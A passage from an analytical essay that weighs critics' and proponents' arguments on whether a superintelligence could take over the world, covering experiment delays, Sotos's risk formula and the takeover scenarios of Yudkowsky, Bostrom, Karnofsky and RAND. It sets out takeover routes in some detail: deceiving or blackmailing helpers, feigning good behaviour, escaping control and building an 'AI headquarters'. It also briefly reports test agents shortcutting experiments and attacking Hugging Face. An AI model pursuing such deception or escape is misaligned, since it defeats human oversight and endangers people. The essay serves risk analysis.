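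Simulation is the obvious substitute for experiments. Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and that people still have to check it against the real process, which runs no faster than before. He's right, but the omissions are often harmless. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with models that leave out nearly everything about the Earth and Moon except how they move. With cells, nobody yet knows which details can safely be left out of a model, and finding out takes experiments.

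### The estimate of thirty years

In *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, Nikita Sokolsky tries to estimate the delay. *AGI Ruin* sketches a takeover that depends on entirely new biological machinery. Sokolsky thinks the sketch assumes the machinery would work without the failed attempts human inventors go through. Until the AI had such machinery, it would depend on "imperfect human hands" for its research.

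He looks at projects famous for their speed, which drew on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, and Moderna produced the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. He finds much longer times for really new technologies: 27 years from the start of the Wright brothers' work to mass-produced aircraft, about 30 for LEDs to become useful for lighting, and 36 from the first synthetic mRNA to a mass-produced mRNA vaccine. He concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could do without people.

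These intervals are a poor measure of how long experiments have to take. Sokolsky counts 40 years from Einstein's theory of relativity to the atomic bomb, but for most of that time nobody was trying to build one. Scientists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the bomb fell on Hiroshima less than seven years later. One reader of *Contra EY* makes a similar objection about submarines. Many inventions also had to wait for better materials, the reader adds, but an AI starting today would already have those materials.

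The same reader suggests that an AI could design its products to avoid proteins whose behaviour is hard to predict, much as a pinball player might avoid the disks. This might make many of the experiments unnecessary, although the AI could still be wrong about which proteins are predictable.

### Getting more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is a well-known argument that a better mind needs far less evidence. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second. The flickers encode a picture of about four million bits, which takes a month and a half to arrive. The next picture comes ten years later. Physicists spend the time between pictures working out what kind of universe could have produced them, and by the third picture they have a decent theory of how objects move in it.

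Eventually the humans discover that the senders are slow and rather stupid aliens who are simulating the human world. The humans talk the aliens into giving them internet access and build tiny machines in the aliens' world. The time from the first conversation to the finished machines is three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that an ideal superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepts a theoretical limit on how much can be learned from data, since one additional bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, but he thinks human science comes nowhere near it.

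A better experimenter could find the right theory with fewer experiments. Suppose there are a million equally likely theories, and each experiment has a yes-or-no result. If every experiment rules out half the remaining theories, 20 experiments are enough to leave one. If every experiment rules out only a tenth, it takes about 130. At one experiment a month, the better experimenter finishes in under two years and the worse one in about eleven, but even the better one can't finish in five experiments. Running many experiments at once would save more time, given enough laboratories.

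The example assumes that useful experiments are available. A computational physicist who writes as titotal argues that pointing a webcam at an apple is not a useful experiment. Under Newton's theory, any two masses attract each other, but the force between two 100-gram apples half a metre apart is only about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on each apple billions of times harder. Video of two falling apples would count slightly against the theory, because the apples don't visibly move towards each other. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he needed a massive ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out the wind.

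Part of this disagreement is about what "considering" a theory means. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, though perhaps not as its favourite theory. titotal takes him to mean that it would assign the theory a fairly high probability. A mind with enormous computing power might well list the right theory among countless others, but it would need a reason to prefer that theory before acting on it, and more frames of the same apple would soon stop providing new evidence. titotal accepts that an AI could develop physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results.

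In the story, the humans also read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the aliens did. So even Yudkowsky's example of extreme intelligence relies on experiments done by others.

### The lesson of AlphaFold

Protein-structure prediction is a real example. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and for decades nobody could reliably calculate the shape from the chain. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicted many shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. Yudkowsky recalls in *AGI Ruin* that critics used to ask how he knew even a superintelligence could solve the problem without a planet-sized supercomputer, and says he hears this less often now.

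Predicting protein structures took far less computing than people had expected. But AlphaFold 2 was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. By 2020 it held well over 150,000 structures, and measuring a single difficult one could take years. AlphaFold spares biologists many new measurements because it was trained on so many earlier ones. No comparable archive exists for molecular machines that nobody has built.

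Sokolsky stressed in 2022 that AlphaFold gave only one shape per protein, although proteins move, and that it left out the metals and other small molecules that attach to them. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, handles many of those molecules. His list of missing features is now dated, but he still seems right on the broader point that predicting a protein's shape is much easier than designing a working factory out of proteins.

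Researchers can also test how well an AI system chooses experiments when it can't look up the answer. The British research funding agency ARIA built Albert, a system that uses commercial language models to propose theories and test them with simulated instruments. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how the agency put Albert into five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. With GPT-5.5, then one of the newest models, Albert found all five laws of the chemistry world, but no more than three of five in the ecology, genetics and physics worlds. Scores had risen considerably over the previous six months, and companies have released stronger models since.

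ARIA counted only the best of three attempts in each world and took no points off for false laws. Albert's results therefore overstate how well a system would do in the real world, where one with three different theories would need further experiments to tell which was right. The instruments also gave results immediately, whereas experiments on cells take time. In early runs, some of the AI agents looked for records of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments themselves. This undermines a test, but in real research it would be a sensible way to save time, because companies and universities hold many unpublished results.

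A more direct test would measure how much a better thinker can get out of old data. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose giving an AI system everything people knew before a scientific breakthrough, and nothing from afterwards, to see whether it can make the breakthrough. If systems regularly passed, Kelly's argument would look much weaker for theories, though not for inventions that somebody has to build and try out.

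### What faster thinking cannot shorten

Some delays consist of thinking, such as choosing a design, planning the work or checking calculations. A faster mind shortens these directly. It does not make cells divide faster, ships cross the ocean sooner or concrete set before it is ready. If *w* is the share of a project that consists of physical waiting, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project takes

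*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*

of its original time. Computer scientists know this kind of sum as Amdahl's law.

If thinking became a hundred times faster, a two-year project that is half thinking and half waiting would still take about a year and four days. Yudkowsky's millionfold speed-up would save only about four more days. If waiting took up only a tenth of the two years, a hundredfold speed-up would cut the project to less than three months.

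The same calculation shortens Sokolsky's 30 years to about 15 if half of that time is physical waiting, and to a little over three if a tenth is. Nobody has measured how much of the time is waiting, so we can't tell from his figure whether people would have decades to react or only a few years.

Better thinking can also shorten some of the waiting. *Contra EY* quotes a forum user who puts the time from raw materials to finished computer chips at roughly 14 to 24 weeks, even in a factory with the right machines. A superintelligence might design machines that do it in ten weeks, or perhaps in one, but somebody would have to build and install them first, which would also take time. A clever planner could also save time by ordering parts early, running several jobs at once or choosing a design that uses parts already in stock.

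Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took much longer to test than to produce. The first batch was ready after 45 days, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December 2020, after large trials in which researchers gave people doses and waited to see who fell ill. Greater intelligence could have done little to shorten that wait. But an AI system that didn't care about side effects would have no reason to run such trials, so the delays of responsible medicine are not a reliable guide to how long a reckless project would take.

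The remaining delay also depends on whether people are willing to help. Another reader of *Contra EY* expects an AI to speed up research considerably if people cooperate, and thinks a need for secrecy could be a big constraint. A secret project has to keep its orders small and explain each of them, while an open one can pay for priority, book a hundred laboratories and ask for results every hour.

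A long delay helps people only if they suspect a threat. Sokolsky doesn't conclude that AI is safe. He predicts that AI systems will spend some 30 years openly helping to run factories and supply chains, and that people will come to think the warnings were silly. He expects the systems to turn on humanity only when they no longer need its help.

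## The view that the danger lies in the means, not the mind

Delays matter because a superintelligence would begin without most of the physical things it needs. Some critics go further and argue that nearly all the danger lies in those things, such as weapons, germs and state institutions. They think ordinary minds with access to them are already dangerous, and that a brilliant mind would be fairly harmless without that access.

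### Central and peripheral systems

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) makes this case in the most detail. Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, starts from locked-in syndrome, in which a patient is awake and can think but can hardly move or speak. He points out that an intelligence in that state, however clever or evil, can't affect anyone. He therefore separates the "central system", which has some degree of intelligence, from the "peripheral systems" it uses to change the world.

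Sotos thinks the peripheral systems determine how much harm is possible. An asteroid could end civilisation with no intelligence at the centre. Joseph Stalin was not a superintelligence, but the Soviet security apparatus carried out his orders and killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Sotos says Stalin's brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

Sotos counts words as a peripheral system because they can alter the physical world. His example is Thomas Paine's 1776 pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution. A chatbot therefore has a peripheral system once somebody reads its replies, and the only mind Sotos calls harmless is one with no output. He accepts the modest claim but disagrees with people who infer the strong one from it.

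But words don't fit neatly into Sotos's scheme. He draws the peripheral systems as separate boxes around the centre, but a superintelligence can use words to gain the other systems. In a scenario of Bostrom's that Sotos discusses, a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and then recruits or tricks people into making it. That system starts with words and ends up with biotechnology. The Stalin example also assumes that he could not have used words to get a security service in Switzerland.

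Sotos calls Bostrom's scenario consistent but thinks it is the wrong thing to worry about today. Malicious people already exist, and they could use what he calls savant software, which far exceeds humans in only one or a few fields. He argues that savant software for biology must arrive before superintelligence, since a superintelligence has to excel at biology along with everything else. That doesn't quite follow, because a general system could become good at biology and other fields at the same time. Even if the human threat comes first, it might still be smaller than the threat from superintelligence.

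### The vulnerability window

Sotos argues that guarding peripheral systems is worthwhile even against a superintelligence, though some people think it pointless because the machine would foresee every defence. He says a machine could become superintelligent within minutes and think of a perfect plan at once, yet still lack something the plan requires, which might be seven billion doses of a vaccine-resistant smallpox or a radio transmitter every thousand feet around the world. He calls the wait for such items a "vulnerability window", during which people could still stop the plan.

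Sotos's examples make the window look long. Nobody would need seven billion doses of a disease that spreads by itself, and he says in the same essay that microbes can spread widely before anyone develops a countermeasure. A planner who wanted to keep the window short would choose a weapon that copies itself. The planner would still need a laboratory and someone to work in it, so the window would remain, but it might last months instead of decades.

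### The formula

Sotos then tries to calculate how much risk a superintelligence would add. Suppose that *N* people or systems are able to end civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same probability *P* of doing it in any year. The chance that one of them does not do it in a given year is 1 − *P*, so the chance that civilisation survives *y* years of all of them is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ny*).

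Setting this equal to one half and solving for *y* gives the median survival time:

ln(0.5) / (*N* ln(1 − *P*)).

For small values of *P* this is very nearly 0.69 divided by *NP*, so twice as many dangerous actors means half as much time.

Sotos imagines 3,000 molecular biologists who know how to cause a civilisation-ending plague, each with a one-in-a-million chance of doing so per year. The median time until one of them does is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same yearly chance shortens the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours. The reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of biologists. Sotos concludes that in a world with many dangerous people, the first superintelligence might hardly matter.

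The arithmetic is correct, but the square comes from the choice to measure risk in lost years. A newcomer adds one chance in a million per year whether it joins 3,000 people or 30,000. Fewer years are lost in the second case because there are fewer left to lose. That doesn't make the newcomer less dangerous, just as cigarettes aren't safe because a man with a week to live loses very little by taking up smoking.

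### One much more dangerous actor

The more important assumption is that the superintelligence is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos first relaxes it by supposing that the yearly risk from the machine is a hundred times that from a biologist. The machine then counts as a hundred biologists, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event". By his formula, a machine that dangerous would shorten the median by about seven and a half years.

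Sotos also considers a "massively more murderous" machine with a yearly chance of 0.05. He regards this as generous, since experts surveyed in 2008 gave only a 5 per cent chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people at any time before 2100. Such a machine is equivalent to 50,000 of his biologists. He does not calculate its effect on the world of 3,000 biologists, but if his formula is extended to actors with different chances, adding the machine lowers the median from 231 years to about 13.

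| Biologists | Median without a superintelligence | Loss from one with a biologist's yearly chance | Median with one at 0.05 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 28 days | 12.8 years |
| 30,000 | 23 years | under 7 hours | 8.5 years |
| 180,000 | 3.9 years | about 11 minutes | 3.0 years |

A murderous superintelligence makes a small difference only if civilisation is likely to end soon anyway. It would shorten civilisation's median survival time by less than a tenth only if that median were about a year and a half or less without it.

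Another of Sotos's examples shows the same thing. He supposes that a plague would cost a billion dollars and counts 2,755 people and families who could afford it. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing one in any given year, the median time until a plague would be 251 years. If just one of them had a 15 per cent chance instead, the median would fall to 4.2 years. Here one bad actor adds more risk than all the others combined, and it isn't clear why a superintelligence could not be that actor.

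Sotos would answer that the human risk really is extreme. The figure of 180,000 is his count of scientists who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, a rough stand-in for people with enough knowledge. He also thinks one in a million is probably too low. But if 180,000 people had each posed that risk every year since 2015, civilisation would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until 2026. Its survival is some evidence that the true number, the true probability or both are smaller, though this evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody would be here to notice if civilisation had ended.

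Motive is also a large part of why a biologist's *P* is low. Hardly anyone who could start a catastrophic plague wants to, if only because it could kill them and their families. Giving the machine the same *P* assumes that it has something like human restraint. People who defend the strong claim usually assume that it doesn't, so they can't learn much from Sotos's first calculation about the power of a machine with bad goals.

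### Independence and a constant chance

The formula treats the actors as independent, but a superintelligence that works through intermediaries would change the other actors' chances of success. If it gave technical help to all 3,000 biologists and made each of them ten times as likely to succeed, the median would fall from 231 years to 23 without the machine doing anything that counts as its own attempt. It could also help the defenders and lower everyone's chances. In both cases the number of actors rises by only one, and most of the effect comes from the change in *P*.

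It's also unclear how to count copies. Karnofsky's several hundred million AI systems might count as one actor if they all follow one plan, or as many if each can go wrong in its own way. The formula gives very different answers in the two cases and provides no rule for choosing between them.

A constant *P* does not fit well with the vulnerability window. While a plan is waiting for physical items, the system's chance of carrying it out is close to zero, and afterwards it may be high. Suppose the machine poses no risk for ten years and then has an even chance of ending civilisation every year. Including the background risk from the 3,000 biologists, civilisation's median survival time is about 11 years. Anyone who estimated *P* from the first decade would have seen no sign of the danger. The delay could also help if people used the ten years to close off the means.

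These objections weaken Sotos's claim that superintelligence is "possibly superfluous" as a concern, but not his distinction between mind and means. Other critics draw a similar distinction without using the formula.

### Power as the ability to change one's surroundings

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that debates about superintelligence conflate intelligence with power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment". They think AI's effects depend on power, and that intelligence is at most one source of it. Like Vinding, they think humans became powerful more through knowledge and tools than through better brains, but they use this point to decide where to put safeguards.

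Narayanan and Kapoor describe the feared catastrophe as happening in two steps. Growing capability gives AI systems more power, and power in the wrong hands leads to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence tend to give up on preventing the first step and try to make sure that very powerful systems have good goals. The two accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to keep this from giving AI systems more power by limiting what the systems can access.

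Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of least privilege, a program gets access only to what its current task needs. Circuit breakers halt an operation that crosses a set limit, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person soon starts approving them without checking. They also expect organisations to hand over power gradually. If a robot tries to steal paperclips because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owners will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

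This works well against a system that makes its mistakes early, but a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass all the early tests. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can use AI to detect it and can examine the internals of the system they are testing. That may be enough, but their case then depends partly on reading the system's mind correctly, which a strategy based on the means was supposed to make less necessary.

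Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception, since a person can do little better than copy the machine's moves, but they expect few important tasks to be like that. They take for granted that the people's own AI tools are on their side. They also exclude military AI, because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but weapons are among the means that matter most here.

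The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar argument about a real case. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport blames OpenAI for adding dangerous features to a common technology, removing restrictions and containing the agents poorly. He is probably right that tighter limits would have prevented much of the harm. But less skilled agents with the same permissions would presumably have done less damage, so the case doesn't show that the mind was unimportant.

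### Lee's trillion dollars

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, argues that "you can't control the world without manpower, infrastructure, natural resources" and similar things, and that a rogue AI would start with none of them. His scepticism dates back to at least 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* summarised five reasons he had given for not fearing rule by machines.

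In an exchange with readers, Lee responds to Karnofsky's argument by granting the AI a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, then asking how it would build an army that could beat everyone else's. He argues that a large factory needs a permit almost everywhere in the developed world, and that local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers will realise that they are making killer robots, and some will tell the government. Building on a deserted Pacific island would avoid local officials, but without a port or airport there, somebody would notice the deliveries. Many small secret workshops could make rifles, but not the heavy equipment a global war would require.

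Lee argues that money buys things only through institutions, and that institutions ask questions. In another discussion with readers, he also argues that much of what a company knows is scattered among its employees, and that if a stranger started asking them all oddly specific questions, the company would probably tell its employees to stop answering. One reader asked in reply whether large organisations have really been so good at resisting fraudulent emails.

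The trillion-dollar example is persuasive about armies, but less so about plans that need no army, such as an attack on systems people already rely on. A reader suggested that an AI in control of an Amazon warehouse could send goods anywhere, because the staff pack what the computer tells them to. Another AI could misdirect traffic through a mapping service. Lee called these good examples but had trouble seeing how anyone would get from traffic jams and toy drones to ruling the world. Both have a point, since software can already give orders nobody questions, but the reader hasn't supplied the rest of the plan.

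A system that destroyed civilisation would lose the people who keep its computers running. Lee argued that few if any robots could repair power lines or replace failed servers. This dependence does protect people, but only until robots can do that work, and only against systems that try to survive.

### Starting without power

The obvious reply to all these critics is that an AI system can acquire power. The philosopher John Hawthorne and his co-authors argue for existential risk from two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Intelligence appears in neither premise, but it is a reason to believe the first, because a capable system might gain power it did not start with.

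Lenin's career offers a reply to Sotos's example. In January 1917 he was living in rented rooms in Zurich, with no office and little money. By November he headed a government in Petrograd, and the state he founded built the security apparatus that Stalin later used. He had a party waiting for him in Russia, German help with the journey and an opponent that was already collapsing. Most exiles in Zurich never came to power. A bad starting position therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will remain harmless, but Lenin also needed a good deal of luck and many willing people.

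An AI would have some advantages over an exile. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks people should worry about them, and about AIs without bodies for the same reason. Grace describes a slower version, in which AI systems come to control the future by gradually gaining power and resources, for instance by earning money and buying things.

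The slow version is harder for Lee to answer because each purchase can be legal and ordinary. A permit office that would object to a robot army has no reason to object to a warehouse. One of Lee's readers also notes that any rule against letting AI spend money would face extreme economic pressure. Lee thinks it quite plausible that people will be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it then turns against them, so his answer is that they shouldn't put it in charge.

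None of this makes acquiring power easy or quick. In *Rethinking AI*, Constantin gives up her earlier doubts that the industry will create real minds, but she still thinks that mastery of the physical world has to come through interaction with it. One can therefore expect superhuman thinking and still regard power as a separate achievement, with its own difficulties and delays. But the critics have not shown that those difficulties would remain too great for a system that is patient and useful to the people around it.

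### Protecting the means

Both sides can agree that people should guard the most dangerous means, whoever might use them. According to Sotos, American nuclear weapons have decades of safeguards against unauthorised use, while many of the systems that supply food, water and energy are connected to the internet without comparable protection. Narayanan and Kapoor would check purchases of the materials for biological weapons. Lee would keep AI away from weapons and key infrastructure. Someone who fears superintelligence has good reason to support these measures too, since each one lengthens the vulnerability window or forces a plan to go through more people.

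Sotos's formula shows why it matters that the protection applies to the means. In the world of 3,000 biologists and one murderous superintelligence, the median is 12.8 years. Background checks that halve the number of dangerous biologists raise the median by about four months. A safeguard that halves everyone's chance of success, including the machine's, doubles the median to about 26 years. However, a real safeguard might stop a clever machine less often than it stops a person.

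People also have to know which means to protect. The last entry in Sotos's chart of threats to civilisation is "New Inventions", which appear only once there is a malevolent superintelligence. He argues that it would have no need to invent anything while people leave the existing means unprotected. That is a good reason to protect them, but if they were all protected, the superintelligence would have a reason to invent something else.

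The agreement does not extend to restricting who may have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want it widely available, so that defenders have good tools and no single company or government holds too much power. They acknowledge that wide availability could let loose an uncontrollable superintelligence, if one is possible, but they think keeping AI in a few hands would worsen the dangers they expect.

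## Takeover scenarios examined step by step

People can better protect the most dangerous means of acting on the world if they have some idea how a catastrophe might unfold. Several writers have therefore described, step by step, how an AI system might go from running on a server to controlling the physical world. In 2014 MIRI asked the public for more such stories in *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. It wanted them partly to help people prepare and partly because a concrete picture of doom probably motivates people more than an abstract argument. A story can motivate people even if it is very unlikely.

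### What a scenario can prove

If every step of a scenario is possible, the scenario refutes the claim that the outcome can't happen. Most takeover scenarios fall a little short of that because they include a machine nobody has built or a deception on a scale nobody has tried. They show only that nobody knows of an impossible step.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) make a claim of about this strength in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They write that there are scenarios for an irreversible loss of human control "without arguments proving their impossibility". They admit that the likelihood is very hard to determine, but argue for precaution because the harm would be so severe. Since it is hard to prove any imagined disaster impossible, the argument needs a further reason to single this one out. One reason they give is that many machine-learning researchers surveyed put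 the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence above 10 per cent.

A scenario can't show that its whole sequence of events is likely. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less probable. "The roofer will come on Friday" is more likely than "the roofer will come on Friday in his brother's van because his own has broken down", although the longer version sounds more believable.

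### Yudkowsky's unwitting helpers

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a scenario that requires very few people. A system first solves a hard problem in molecular design, using only computers. It orders components from commercial laboratories, and a courier delivers them to someone the system has paid, blackmailed or deceived. That person combines them as instructed, without knowing what they are for. The result is a crude machine that accepts further instructions and builds a better machine, which builds a better one still. Yudkowsky imagines the whole sequence might take about a week.

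The laboratory, the courier and the helper each do a small and fairly ordinary job, so they have little reason to refuse and not much to report. This avoids much of the indirect-influence objection, but nearly all the difficulty then lies in getting the machines to work, and nobody has built anything like them. If the first one fails, as first attempts usually do, the system has to order more components and give its helper a reason. A few months of failed attempts would give everyone involved more chances to ask questions.

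Many readers stop believing the story at this point. MIRI quoted Yudkowsky's steps in its appeal and asked for takeover routes that relied little on advanced nanotechnology and used only what ordinary scientists expected within fifteen years, by 2029.

One participant answered with a parody set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, outcompetes every human clerk, ends up doing the calculations of every big company and takes over the world. In reality, calculating machines spread to everyone and gave nobody that kind of power. The participant objects that takeover stories give the AI sole use of a technology that would have arrived anyway. If molecular machines are possible, other laboratories might have them too, along with some defences.

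That objection is good against scenarios where many parties have similar tools. It is weaker if one system is far ahead, because a lead of a few months would be enough for a plan that takes a week. Whether any system could get that far ahead depends on how AI develops, and a story that assumes the lead from the start is not evidence either way.

### Bostrom's four phases

Bostrom's scenario in *Superintelligence* has more to say about how the lead might arise. As *Superintelligence 8*, another instalment of the reading-group guide, summarises it, there are four phases:

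1. Before the critical point, researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful at improving itself. The researchers are the intermediaries, since they supply the computers and make the changes.
2. The system takes over most of the work of improving itself, and its capabilities rise very fast. Its intermediaries are now mainly software and hardware.
3. It prepares in secret. It makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice and, if necessary, escapes from human control. It works through its keepers and anyone else it can deceive.
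4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition. By then it presumably acts through machines and weapons that it controls.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. He counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. A system that was better than all of humanity at strategy, hacking and weapons research would have more or less won already. Most of the doubt is therefore about the second phase, in which the system acquires such abilities. Bostrom thinks a system could use one strong skill to gain others, for example by using its skill at AI research to give itself social skills.

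The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubts that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare with humans roughly as humans compare with mice. Davis asks what would follow if it compared with humans more as an elephant does with a mouse, since elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them.

The readers' discussion tested one of the superpowers. One reader worried about an AI that trades shares so well that it gathers a significant part of the world's wealth. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets first, and joked that anyone buying shares would then have to sign for them in person, on paper and in blood, to prove they were not a robot. People can close a channel when someone is winning too much through it, so success can expose a plan as well as failure. A system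 in Bostrom's third phase would therefore have to avoid looking too successful.

### Karnofsky's headquarters

Karnofsky's scenario doesn't need the second phase, because it relies on large numbers of roughly human-level systems. He estimates several hundred million copies by assuming that training the first such system takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running 300 million copies for one year. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million, still more than any company employs.

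In the main version of the story, described in an appendix on Cold Takes, people give the AIs most of their means of acting on the world. Companies run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and let them take part in business decisions and operate cars, robots and perhaps military drones. The AIs mostly cause no trouble while their numbers grow. Occasionally one does, but nobody stops using AI because of it.

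The AIs are vulnerable because most of the servers are in a few places, which people could attack or switch off. They therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they can safely run servers, do research and build robots. Human allies could acquire it in their own names. The AIs might recruit these allies by deceiving them, threatening them, or honestly promising to treat them better once AIs are in charge. Alternatively, the AIs could keep using a company's servers while appearing to do the company's work, or reach an agreement with a government.

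Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run very few AIs. He thinks this could be worse in some ways, because a single escaped system would find plenty of computers to rent and little competition for them. The researcher Carl Shulman describes this situation as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks".

None of this requires an unknown technology at the start, so it is easier to believe than Yudkowsky's version. But it involves far more people, including landlords, bankers, suppliers, builders and local officials, and many of them would notice something odd. Karnofsky accepts that people could see the AIs at the headquarters seeking independence and doing some unethical things, but he supposes they would not be sure how serious the threat was. By the time they were sure, the headquarters might be too well armed to attack, as some small countries are today.

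This is plausible if governments disagree or hesitate, as they often do. It also depends on the AIs staying united, including the ones people use to guard against the others. If one AI in ten told people what was going on, the scenario would go very differently.

### Why people would follow an AI

The scenarios are rather vague about how an AI would win over large numbers of people. Napoleon and Genghis Khan relied on more than intelligence to win followers, who saw them in person, heard them speak and had watched them win. A system that communicates through text or a synthetic voice would lack some of these advantages. It could hire a front man, but then it would depend on him, and he might keep the power for himself.

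Money and threats secure help less reliably than loyalty does, because authorities can freeze accounts and a blackmailed helper has a strong reason to change sides. Controlling territory would not guarantee a takeover either. Vladimir Putin has a large army and nuclear weapons but has still had great difficulty imposing his will on a neighbouring country, and an AI would need to do a lot of work to reach even his position.

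Researchers can now measure how persuasive AI systems are, so they don't have to rely on historical examples such as Napoleon. The scenarios also differ in how much loyalty they require. Yudkowsky's helper runs one errand, whereas Karnofsky's allies have to keep a secret for months or years.

Some of the scenarios suggested in response to MIRI's appeal don't depend on loyalty. In one, the AI gives such good advice to anyone who asks that the people and organisations who follow it prosper and the others fall behind, until the AI effectively governs the world. In another, it runs a very successful business and builds up its position over many years. Nobody in these scenarios has to betray anyone, and the intermediaries have selfish reasons to carry on.

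But people who follow advice because it works may stop when it no longer does. An adviser can lead them only toward outcomes they think they want, unless they have lost the ability to judge. The business route has a similar limit. A participant pointed out that monopoly laws restrict how large a company can become, and that a chief executive can negotiate a merger but can't hire scientists and tell them to start producing nerve gas. Another replied that an AI in charge of a company like Google could buy up makers of military robots without giving a reason, and that journalists would invent plausible ones for it. I expect both are right within limits. People will do unusual things for someone in authority, but mostly the kinds of things they expect someone in that position to ask for.

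### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer led a project on this question at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, and describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team of three started from the sceptical hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove it wrong. This reverses the burden of proof set by Bengio and colleagues, who ask sceptics to show that a catastrophe is impossible. If the risk were 5 per cent, or even 50, neither standard of proof could be met.

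The RAND team looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. It found disease harder to rule out, because it thought engineered diseases could come close to killing everyone. Still, a plague that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, the AI would then have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but far more powerful greenhouse gases could if someone made enough of them. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report as calling the use of such gases "a true extinction threat", although the team was unsure how AI would help bring it about.

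According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to succeed:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people to support it.

The team concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all four, but that someone could plausibly build one that did, perhaps unintentionally. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a partly similar list of requirements for a loss of control. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems can't cause one, and adds that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The list omits the ability to carry on without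 people, because an AI could take control of people and still rely on them.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, emphasizes this difference in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*. It argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or roughly one in 8,000, and the country surrendered. An AI that had taken control could then cause extinction by any method and at any speed it chose.

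Causing human extinction is indeed much harder than overpowering humanity, and RAND's results are little help in judging whether an AI could do the latter. But the Rotterdam figure makes conquest look too easy. The German army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for several days, and the occupation that followed needed soldiers, police and cooperative officials. An AI would have to find people or machines to do those jobs.

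The Observatory also complains that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only three methods. One reader replied that the obvious first step would be to name a fourth. The Observatory concedes that its own account is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it. That is fair, but then it is hard to see how anyone could be very confident either way.

### An invented chain of ten steps

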